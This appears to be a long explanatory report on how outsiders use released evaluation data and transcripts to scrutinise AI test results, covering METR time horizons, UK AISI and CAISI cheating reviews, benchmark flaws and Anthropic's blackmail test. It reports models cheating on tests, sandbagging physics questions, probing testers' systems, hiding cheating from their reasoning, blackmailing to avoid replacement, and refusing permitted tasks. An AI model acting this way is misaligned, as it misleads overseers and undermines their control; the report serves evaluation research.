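METR doesn't really dispute this. The lead author writes in notes that one prominent model's forecast for an automated coder can move from 2028 to 2050 depending on how fast growth accelerates, and that there is little data on that acceleration. So the chart is decent evidence about past growth, but readers who disagree about whether growth will speed up can't use it to settle the question.

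The same re-analysis also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For what seems to have been Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes and the outsider's was about 5. The outsider had assumed that METR's figure described a task of typical difficulty for its length and so left out unusually hard ones. METR staff explained that they fit their curve to every task at each length, including the hard ones. The outsider then conceded having described METR's method incorrectly, but didn't withdraw the lower estimate.

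Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected the difference came from mixing tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length METR had only estimated. The estimates are much noisier, which would make tasks of the same length look more varied in difficulty than they are. The released data labels the two kinds, but Barry admitted the label wasn't clearly named. The outsider said they had mostly used the data as released, without looking closely at where the times came from.

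This is a milder form of the missing-probabilities problem from the worked example in the first section. The outsider had the data and considerable statistical skill, but didn't know enough about how METR had collected the data. Fortunately, the people who did know were reading the comments.

### A task contributor's private-task result

*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* repeats the analysis using only the tasks that METR classed as fully private. Some task descriptions and solutions were available online, and the contributor, who wrote one of the tasks, wondered whether models were doing well because they had seen this material in training.

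In the first analysis, using only the private tasks instead of all the tasks moved the projected date for models completing month-long tasks from before 2030 to mid-2039.

Two of the paper's authors replied that the contributor had removed the tasks that take a few seconds as well as the public ones, being unsure how private the short tasks were. METR had written those short tasks itself and never published the problems. Without them, the older models failed everything and had no measurable horizon, so the trend covered only about two years of models instead of six. One author calculated that the shorter period and having only 32 tasks together made the uncertainty in the trend about seven times larger. When he ran a similarly restricted version, the 80% interval for the date ran from early 2026 to mid-2047.

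After putting the short tasks back, the contributor got a date of mid-2030, only about half a year later than with all the tasks, and corrected the post. The contributor also wrote that it would have made sense to show METR the numbers first.

The correction removed the evidence that leaked tasks had a large effect, though with so few private tasks a moderate effect was still possible. Barry later repeated the check for METR on the larger suite. For most models, dropping the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by 5–10%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. Barry thinks the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. Outsiders can redo his calculation, but they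 can't check Anthropic's statement about the training data.

The contributor also noticed that METR's data listed the easy version of their own task as taking 18 hours and the hard version as taking 10, so at least one of those estimates must be wrong. Very few people could have noticed this, because spotting the error required both the published task lengths and knowledge of the private task. However, when the contributor re-ran the analysis without any of the tasks whose lengths were estimated, the overall trend hardly changed.

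### The people who set the human times

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticizes the human baselines. METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and the original paper had roughly three successful human attempts per HCAST task. METR paid the contractors by the hour, so most had a reason to work slowly. It offered bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task could get the largest one. Witkin argues that the chart supports no meaningful conclusions.

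Witkin's best evidence comes from METR's own paper. On a set of problems from METR's codebase, the engineers who maintained the code finished 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If that gap applied to other tasks, a model with a five-hour horizon might only be doing work that takes an expert an hour or less. He also points out that no model in the paper passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which were most like real work.

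METR didn't comment before the article came out. In notes from the same month, METR's lead author accepts some of these points, including that top engineers would be faster and that horizons vary enormously between kinds of work. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. But he argues that these problems don't affect the doubling time much, because the tasks differ so much in length.

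Some arithmetic supports him. If experts were ten times faster than the contractors on the longest tasks but no faster on the shortest, with the gap growing smoothly in between, task lengths that now differ by a factor of 10,000 would differ by a factor of 1,000. A seven-month doubling time would become a little over nine months. This would matter to a forecaster, but growth would still be exponential.

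Witkin's criticism therefore weakens claims such as "this model can do five-hour tasks" far more than it weakens the evidence for the long-run trend. The recent trend is more vulnerable to it. A colleague of the lead author pointed out that METR has no human completion times for most of the longest tasks, so if it systematically misjudges their length, it could also misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

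Witkin was also right that METR's intervals leave out uncertainty about the human times. Barry, who had the individual times, estimated in March 2026 that a single contractor's time was usually within a factor of three of the task's true length, and a researcher's estimate within a factor of four. He thought correcting for this might reduce the newest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out no reduction at all or one as large as 60%. Outsiders had asked for the individual times so they could make this correction themselves. Without them, Korenblit's re-fit had to use a rough figure from a comment by Barry.

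### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculation. Its code had penalised steep curves, a common technique called regularisation that stops a statistical model from fitting noise too closely. The penalty made every curve a bit too flat, which moved the point where the curve crosses 50% towards longer tasks for strong models and shorter tasks for weak ones. This made progress look slightly faster than it was.

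Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. *Planned Obsolescence*'s "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)", whose author works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to about 12, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

It isn't clear who found the error. METR says in its update log only that it "corrected a regularization mistake". Barry and the METR employee don't name anyone in their accounts either, and none of them credits an outsider, so the correction is not good evidence that publishing the code led to the discovery. The task contributor had rebuilt the method and reproduced METR's main results without reporting a problem, which is understandable because a faithful copy of a method can easily include its mistakes.

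Open code did help afterwards, because anyone can run the analysis with and without the penalty and see how much difference it made, without having to trust METR. Barry also tested many other ways of analysing the data, including a curve that an outsider, Gus Hamilton, had already fitted to METR's results.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistaken penalty | 14.5 hours |
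| Corrected | 12 hours |
| Corrected, treating every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Corrected, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Corrected, private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Corrected, private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The third row looks odd because giving the model a better record lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. A logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently, which makes it cross 50% at a longer task length. No task takes more than 30 hours, so there are few long tasks to counteract this shift. Without the easy failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

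The mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already disclosed. Most of Barry's alternatives give estimates below 12 hours, but METR's interval could mislead readers into thinking the true value was more likely to be far above 12 hours than below it, because the interval's upper end is more than five times the estimate.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its general release and could not produce a time horizon it trusted. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or breaks the task's rules to get a better score. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

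METR normally counts cheating as failure. It also calculated the results with those attempts dropped or counted as successes. The table compares the three methods using a version of the invented model from earlier, which again passes 80% of its attempts at 30-minute tasks. Of its ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, two are honest passes, four are honest failures and four are cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented model | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval for Sol |
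|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 2 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop the attempts | 3.2 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 25 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the last row, the invented model gets a horizon of 25 hours, although it attempted no task longer than eight hours. The curve is so flat that it crosses 50% far beyond the data. Sol's two higher figures also rely on extrapolation, because METR's longest task takes no more than 30 hours and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

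The 11.3-hour figure is closer to the length of METR's tasks, but it depends on METR having caught all the cheating. It could also be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Dropping the cheating attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR said none of the three numbers was a robust measurement.

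METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks, and that it fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This seems reasonable, but it means the safety judgement didn't come from the time-horizon test.

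Outsiders could check less for Sol than for earlier models. They knew the method and the task lengths, which was enough to see why the figures of 71 and 270 hours were extrapolations. But METR's post didn't include the runs, the cheating rate or the number of flagged attempts, so they couldn't test a different rule for what counted as cheating. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. An unreliable result like Sol's may therefore never reach its results page, even though outsiders would have the most to argue about in such cases.

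METR had also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR said the review hadn't changed any of its conclusions, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

The model's tendency to cheat was easier to confirm than its time horizon. OpenAI described cheating in its system card. In August, after reaching a score of 94% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a public benchmark, a software developer reported finding the model cheating on it (jumploops, 2026, *Sol loves to cheat*).

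The safety implications of the cheating are less clear. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, since that model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. This argument is sensible, but it means outside readers could take either more cheating or less as a bad sign.

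### How the press reported it

Journalists mostly got the main point across. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* stated the problem in its headline and compared METR's results to a scale that reads 130 pounds when someone is barefoot and over 3,000 when they put on boots, which is a reason to doubt the scale. A reader who knows no statistics could understand from this why the numbers were unreliable. The article gave the 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures but not their confidence intervals.

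The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* also left out the intervals and the 71-hour estimate. It explained that the numbers were barely usable, then compared Sol with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview under the heading "Messy data, but Mythos still leads". METR's results couldn't support that ranking, because Mythos Preview had scored at least 16 hours and even the lowest of the three estimates for Sol had an interval reaching 40 hours. *GPT-5.6 Sol schummelt*, in the German trade press, repeated The Decoder's range, again without intervals.

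*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reported all three estimates, the interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR's warning in a few short paragraphs, so the uncertainty could fit in an ordinary news story.

The most alarmed version came from the Chinese site Sina, whose *OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026) announced a cheating scandal and the highest cheating rate in history, and asked whether super-AI had learned to lie systematically to humans. METR's narrower claim covered only public models it had tested with one software setup. METR also said that the wording of its instructions could affect how often a model cheats.

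### How much the release changed

None of the re-analyses overturned METR's finding that time horizons have grown exponentially, and some support it. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced the logistic curve with one that assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. The new curve predicted held-out results somewhat better, and the horizons of models since 2023 still doubled about every 130 days. Gulyas's paper is a personal project that nobody has formally reviewed, but the re-analysis with four growth curves found a similar doubling time of 4.3 months when it assumed steady growth. Both used METR's tasks and human completion times, so they confirm METR's calculation more than the data behind it.

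The release was more useful for showing how uncertain the other claims were. METR's intervals already gave readers reason not to put much trust in a single model's horizon. Outsiders added that the data couldn't show which of the rival forecasts was right and that the intervals didn't account for errors in the human times. METR's staff have largely agreed. At least one reader of the task contributor's post wrote that it had made them much less willing to take time horizons at face value. That reader probably ended up with a more accurate view, even though the post's most striking number was wrong.

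Run-level results can also be useful without a fitted curve. The METR employee who described the March correction didn't take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally and looked instead at the 19 software engineering tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four every time. Partly because of this, the employee decided in early 2026 that a forecast made weeks earlier, of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, had been much too low. The count doesn't depend on where a curve crosses 50%, though it still depends on METR's guesses about how long those tasks take.

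## Agent transcripts that changed the reading of scores

METR's run-level results show outsiders which attempts a model passed, but not how it passed them or why it failed the others. Transcripts can show both, and in several cases they have changed the interpretation of the scores.

Transcripts matter most for tests of agents, AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or command line. An agent may take hundreds of steps, but most tests score them all as a single pass or fail.

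### Refusals that counted as failures

In *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025), UK AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from its own hacking tests. Nine models from two developers had each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. They worked on a simulated Linux computer with five tools, one of which only checked whether a proposed flag was correct. An attempt ended when the model found the flag, ran out of room for more text or used 2.5 million tokens.

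The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once, two to four times as many as models from early 2024. To find out whether some failures had causes other than a lack of skill, the researchers read a sample of failed attempts, measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched for telling phrases, and had another AI model label the messages in a subset.

The worst problem involved a model that UK AISI calls B4. In about 30% of its attempts, B4 did almost nothing but refuse, and 95% of its messages in those attempts were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted these messages to the tool for checking flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring system recorded each of these attempts as a failure to hack.

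How much refusals lower a score depends on how they are spread across tasks. Suppose a model would solve a task in 20% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. If it refuses none of ten attempts, it has an 89% chance of at least one success. If it refuses 30% of the time at random, the chance falls only to 78%, but if it refuses all ten attempts, the chance is zero. B4's refusals may have clustered in this way. The researchers examined one failed attempt at each of ten tasks that no model had solved, and in seven of those attempts B4 hardly used its two main tools.

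Other models gave up more gradually. On unsolved tasks, between 20% and 60% of the messages from three older models said the task was impossible, asked for more information or gave instructions to a user who wasn't there. One message in which a fourth model gave up began "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". Two models barely used their reasoning mode even though UK AISI had set it to high.

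Given these findings, some of the failures are better read as missing data. UK AISI thinks B4 might have scored much higher without the refusals, but it doesn't know how much higher, or whether fixing the other problems would have helped the other models. The refusals are also ambiguous. They are mildly reassuring about what B4 would do for an ordinary user, but they don't show what it could do for someone who had found a jailbreak.

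Outsiders could learn from the study how pass rates go wrong, but they couldn't use it to correct any particular model's score, because UK AISI had anonymised all nine models. They also had to read the full version to learn about the model whose score refusals had lowered most. The shorter summary, UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, leaves that model out, and the highest refusal rate it gives is 10%.

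### Passes that did not show the skill

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old transcripts for cheating that might have inflated scores. Hamin and Edelman, who published the results for CAISI in late 2025, count a solution as cheating if it exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the task works.

| Test | How models cheated | Share of all runs that passed by cheating (at least) |
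|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding the answer or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | Reading a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfying the automatic checks without properly fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known vulnerabilities) | Crashing the server some other way | 4.8% |

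These averages are small, but they can hide larger effects on particular models. The 0.2% came entirely from OpenAI's o4-mini, the only one of the five models that CAISI found passing tasks this way. It did so on 5 of 498 tasks, so its score was about one percentage point too high. In one case, o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it switched off the check instead.

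The 4.8% is also a share of all runs, including failed ones. If models had passed 20% of their runs (an invented figure), cheating would account for almost a quarter of the passes. Other testers have found bigger effects. According to CAISI's *Background*, when the testing company Scale AI blocked its agents from a site that hosts many benchmarks, their performance fell by about 15%.

Some of the cheating still demonstrated a skill. On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server stop responding by exploiting a specific vulnerability, but it flooded the server with random data instead. This is poor evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the vulnerability, but some evidence that it could take a weakly protected server offline, and the method might not matter to the server's owner. Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that "a win is a win" and reply that a test is supposed to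 predict what an agent will do elsewhere. An agent that passes by finding a walkthrough will probably do worse on a new problem without one.

Models looked up Cybench solutions partly because CAISI had never told them not to, so those passes are better evidence of a badly specified test than of a model's willingness to break rules. CAISI has since rewritten its rules, taken its coding tests offline and limited internet access in its hacking tests, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

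In 2026 UK AISI measured how often models try to cheat, whether or not they succeed. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this tried to cheat in some of the hacking tests. CyberScoop lists the five models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. One of the OpenAI models is GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had already spoiled METR's estimate of its time horizon. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

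The 14.1% counts attempts, most of which may have achieved nothing, but a reader could easily mistake it for the share of runs with inflated scores. CAISI also found that attempts were much more common than successes. Every model it checked tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and none guessed correctly. UK AISI says that it reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

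Failed attempts can still matter for safety. UK AISI once set up a hacking task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems and set off a security alert. In a pass rate, this run would count as an ordinary failure.

### An airline test with 25 flawed tasks

Kirgis and colleagues argue that people conclude from an agent's score that the agent has the skill being tested, that the skill will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to use. They think a pass or fail can't support any of these conclusions without a transcript. Their main example is τ-Bench Airline, a set of 50 tasks in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer. The agent has to look up bookings in a database and follow the airline's written policy.

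The study tested 13 models and measured how often an agent would complete the same task correctly five times in a row. An agent that gets a task right 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of doing so five times running.

To find faulty tasks, the researchers looked for those that nearly every agent failed and those that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two AI models then read failed runs alongside the airline's policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent had really made a mistake. Afterwards, people checked every task and concluded that 25 of the 50 were flawed. In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy, for example by requiring a prohibited cancellation. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

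Removing the flawed tasks raised the average score across the models from 20.8% to 40.0%. That is equivalent to 10.4 of 50 tasks before the removal and 10 of 25 after it, so the agents had almost never succeeded consistently on the flawed tasks. The average nearly doubled because those tasks no longer counted against them.

The original score was clearly too low, but 40.0% may be too high. The search started from tasks with suspicious failures, and the AI judges were told to ignore runs that had passed, so they could easily have missed a flaw that let agents pass undeservedly. A separate review by an Amazon team gives some reassurance that the flaws they did find are real, since 20 of the 24 tasks it flagged were among the same 25.

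The same transcripts made some agents look less trustworthy. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline that read only the scores would have underestimated both agents' abilities and missed this difference between them.

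### Flaws that outsiders found in public material

UK AISI and CAISI read transcripts of their own tests. Public transcripts let people who had no role in a test check it for mistakes and let outside testers show their evidence.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a public project run from Princeton University that tests nine models on nine existing agent benchmarks. They completed 21,730 runs for about $40,000 and released all the logs. On one web-research benchmark, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the correct answer in the benchmark's published dataset or in a research paper. They also saw agents book flights with the wrong credit card, which scores zero, the same as doing nothing.

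On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these obstacles didn't necessarily cause the failures, since an agent that got past one problem might have failed at the next. They couldn't afford to rerun the tasks with each problem fixed.

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 testing models on τ-Bench Airline with an agent included in the benchmark's official code. They discarded the results after finding that several of the worked examples used to guide the agent came from the test itself. The examples had been in the public code all along, but the team noticed them only after using an AI tool to analyse the transcripts.

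SWE-bench Verified had a similar leak. Each of its 500 tasks gives an agent a copy of a real software project from before someone fixed a certain bug. In September 2025, users of the benchmark reported that some copies also contained the project's later history. An agent could search that history and read the fix.

The benchmark's public leaderboard hosts transcripts for the agents on it, so users could check how much the loophole had affected the rankings. CAISI also searched its own transcripts and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes looked at later changes, but never at the official fix for the bug it was working on. The loophole therefore probably had little effect on the scores in CAISI's runs.

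CAISI also learned from other people's transcripts that other testers ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while it had been running the benchmark with internet access. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setup. Anyone comparing CAISI's scores with the others would have unknowingly compared results from different test conditions.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create. The audit examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. Because of how the problems were chosen, the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but 82 problems are still 16% of its 500. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The faulty checks make scores too low, while the leaked fixes and the training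 exposure make them too high, so readers can't correct a score by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, changed its rules after users found cheating. Its *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a transcript for every passing attempt, and an AI judge checks each transcript for shortcuts. The organisers gave a score of zero to attempts in which one company's agent had downloaded the solution.

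This rule should catch many undeserved passes, but it won't reveal undeserved failures. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing the defects raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the agents' ranking. A customer looking for the best agent would therefore have lost little by using the faulty version, but a regulator comparing an agent's score with a fixed threshold could have reached the wrong decision.

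### Whether anyone can read so much text

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens. Reading them all would take one person roughly 60 years of full-time work, though much of the text probably repeats. AI models therefore do most of the reading.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes one such system. Three AI models each read a transcript along with the task's intended solution, its score, and a list of behaviours that do and don't count as cheating. Each model rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and the system flags the transcript if the average is at least 5. People then reviewed every successful case of cheating that CAISI reported. CAISI started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, because it could remove false alarms later but might never learn about cheating the system had missed.

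People still have to check the transcripts that an AI reviewer flags, as an invented example shows. Suppose models cheat successfully in 30 of 10,000 runs, and the reviewer catches 27 of them but also flags 1% of the honest runs. It will flag about 127 transcripts, of which only 27 involve cheating. People can read 127 transcripts and remove the false alarms. But they won't read the three cheating runs that the reviewer missed, so the final count is a minimum.

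Cost is a smaller obstacle. UK AISI paid about £30 to have an AI model check 90 of its longest transcripts for one type of statement. At that rate, checking all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100, and probably less because many were shorter.

The airline study is useful here because Kirgis and colleagues published the error rates of their AI judges. They calculated those rates by treating their own manual review, which found 25 flawed tasks, as correct.

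| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Flawed tasks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's human reviewers | 24 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 | 1 |

Someone who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed with the manual review on 10 of the 50 tasks, and the two human teams disagreed with each other on 9, so by this measure it did almost as well as a second group of people. The AI judges may have missed more flaws than the table shows, because the manual reviewers worked from an initial list that the judges had produced, and the table counts a task as sound if both overlooked its flaw.

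These error rates may not hold for other tasks, such as spotting cheating. UK AISI tested its 2026 monitor on examples of cheating that people had already found, so the test can't show how often the monitor misses cheating that people also overlook. Stein, Brown and colleagues add in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces* that some failures are visible only when a reviewer compares several transcripts, so a system that judges each transcript alone will miss them.

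AI judges also tend to find what their instructions describe. The tool *Hodoscope* instead helps people explore patterns across many transcripts. Its developers used it to discover a leak in Commit0, a benchmark in which most of a project's code is removed and an agent has to rewrite it. Outsiders can increasingly use tools like these. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, UK AISI helped build Inspect Scout, which is open source, and the two institutes have contributed to a joint guide on designing and validating AI reviewers.

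One confirmed example can be enough to show that a test is flawed, so the objection that nobody can read so much transcript text is weak against claims of that kind. It is much stronger against claims that a model rarely or never misbehaves, because those depend on how much the reviewers missed.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and transcripts often include it. For example, Kirgis and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it should deliberately get physics questions wrong because doing too well would be penalised.

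UK AISI's 2026 study found that models frequently cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides for itself how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. Asking the models afterwards was also inconclusive. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI also reported that its models' written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring their behaviour.

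Finding nothing suspicious in a model's reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that the model had no bad intentions. The record of its actions is more reliable. If an agent downloads a solution, the transcript will normally show the download whether or not the agent explained it, and that is enough to reject the pass. Explaining why the agent did it is harder, and outsiders may not get its full reasoning. Even UK AISI didn't have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

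## The Claude Opus 4 blackmail test and its released code

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being replaced. The dispute over why it did so became front-page news. Readers could take the behavior as evidence of a harmful tendency, or as the product of a scenario that left the model little choice. Outsiders had only Anthropic's short description until a month later, when Anthropic released a larger study with its code, which let them change the scenario and see how the results changed.

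### The scenario and the caveats beside it

Anthropic reported the test in the same system card as the model's biology results. The model played an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt, which sets out a model's role before a conversation starts, Anthropic also instructed it "to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals".

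Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of runs even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values and was more capable. It did so more often when the emails implied that the replacement had different values, but Anthropic gave no figure. Earlier models also attempted blackmail, but less often.

Anthropic printed the main caveat directly below the 84% figure. The model strongly preferred ethical ways of arguing for its survival, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the designers left it only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic described such extreme actions as "rare and difficult to elicit" and said they didn't seem to reflect a tendency in ordinary contexts.

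A behaviour can be rare overall and still occur in 84% of runs of one scenario. Outsiders couldn't tell how different from ordinary use a scenario had to be before the model resorted to blackmail. The system card's section on blackmail was three paragraphs long and didn't include the full prompt, a transcript or the number of runs.

### Which caveats survived in the press

The headline of Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, didn't mention that the engineer was fictional, but the summary below it did. The article also reported that the test gave the model two options and that the model preferred ethical means, and it called the scenario "highly contrived". PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline, then told readers that it "requires context".

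The Axios article *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned the "fictional emails" and explained that Anthropic's stricter safety rating for the model was largely about weapons. A trade site wrongly claimed that the blackmail had led to the rating, which suggested that Anthropic had treated the blackmail as a much more serious danger than it had.

News coverage often left out the instruction about goals. eWeek's *New AI Model Threatens Blackmail After Implication It Might Be Replaced* quoted the instruction in full and kept the condition attached to the 84% figure. Ynetnews' *Claude Opus 4 AI tried to blackmail its creators* and the business site Quartz replaced the instruction with much more neutral wording.

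| Source | What the model was supposed to consider |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | The long-term consequences of its actions for its goals |
| eWeek | The same |
| Fortune | The long-term consequences of its actions |
| Ynetnews | Its available courses of action |
| Quartz | Its next steps |

Someone who read only the last two versions could easily think the model had started pursuing its own goals without encouragement. Quartz also quoted Anthropic's statement that every version of the model it tested "can be made to act inappropriately" to preserve itself, but left out the start of the sentence, which limited the claim to extreme situations and prompts that encouraged strategic reasoning.

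The missing words may matter a lot. In *SchemeArena* (2026), a separate set of tests, adding an explicit long-term goal sharply increased scheming, to between 74% and 81% in four models. Its scenarios differed from Anthropic's, so the results don't show how much the instruction contributed to the 84% Anthropic reported.

A member of Anthropic's alignment team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to produce something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It clearly did, but policymakers who remember the blackmail may not remember the conditions that produced it.

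### The June 2025 study and its code

The follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment* by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate reached 96%, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*.

*Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes a post in which Lynch said he had gone through hundreds of versions of the prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude, and was shocked to find that they also worked on every other frontier model. The long search supports Anthropic's claim that the behaviour was difficult to elicit. But if the prompts had exploited some quirk of Claude, they probably wouldn't have worked so widely.

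Lynch and colleagues found that a conflict between the developer's goals and the agent's was enough to cause misbehaviour, as was a threat to replace the agent or reduce its autonomy. Instructions not to cause harm reduced the misbehaviour but didn't eliminate it.

Lynch and colleagues also compared runs according to whether the model's written reasoning treated the scenario as real or as a test. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when it treated the scenario as real. This is evidence against the idea that the model blackmailed only because it recognised a harmless story and played along. It isn't conclusive, because Lynch and colleagues didn't randomly assign the model's beliefs. Something else in its reasoning could have led it both to mention a test and to refrain from blackmail.

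The released code included the prompts, so outsiders could read their exact wording, edit them and run them on other models. For example, *Apollo Research did not find any instances of egregious misalignment* objected that the system prompt created "a strange internal tension" before the model faced any threat of shutdown. The three paragraphs in the system card did not contain enough detail for a reader to make this objection.

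More importantly, outsiders could now estimate some of the missing probabilities themselves. To interpret an 84% blackmail rate, a reader needs to know how often the model would still blackmail someone if the scenario gave it another option or a different goal, or were more believable. The released code let readers remove one feature of the scenario and measure the difference, rather than guess from the system card alone.

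### What happened when outsiders changed the test

Giving models an independent channel for raising concerns had the largest effect. Hryszko reports that when Gomez (2025) did this with ten models, their average blackmail rate fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. This suggests that the lack of alternatives drove much of the behaviour. But Gomez also found that two models used sensitive information as leverage even without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy.

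Another outsider made the scenario more realistic and got a less reassuring result. This writer gradually removed details that felt artificial or made the misbehaviour easier to defend, but never found a version in which Claude Opus 4 consistently behaved well. The writer came to think that the model deceived people and resisted shutdown much more often than they had expected from Anthropic's description.

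Hryszko's own experiment varied only the prompt's description of the model's relationship with its colleagues. The model managed email for a fictional company whose chief executive was having an affair. In one version, the team had valued the model's judgement for 18 months. In another, colleagues doubted its reliability and a review would decide its future. A neutral version gave facts about the company. Hryszko ran each version 200 times on each of four models.

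| Model | Neutral | Trusting | Distrustful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.5% | 19.0% | 37.5% |
| Grok-4 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

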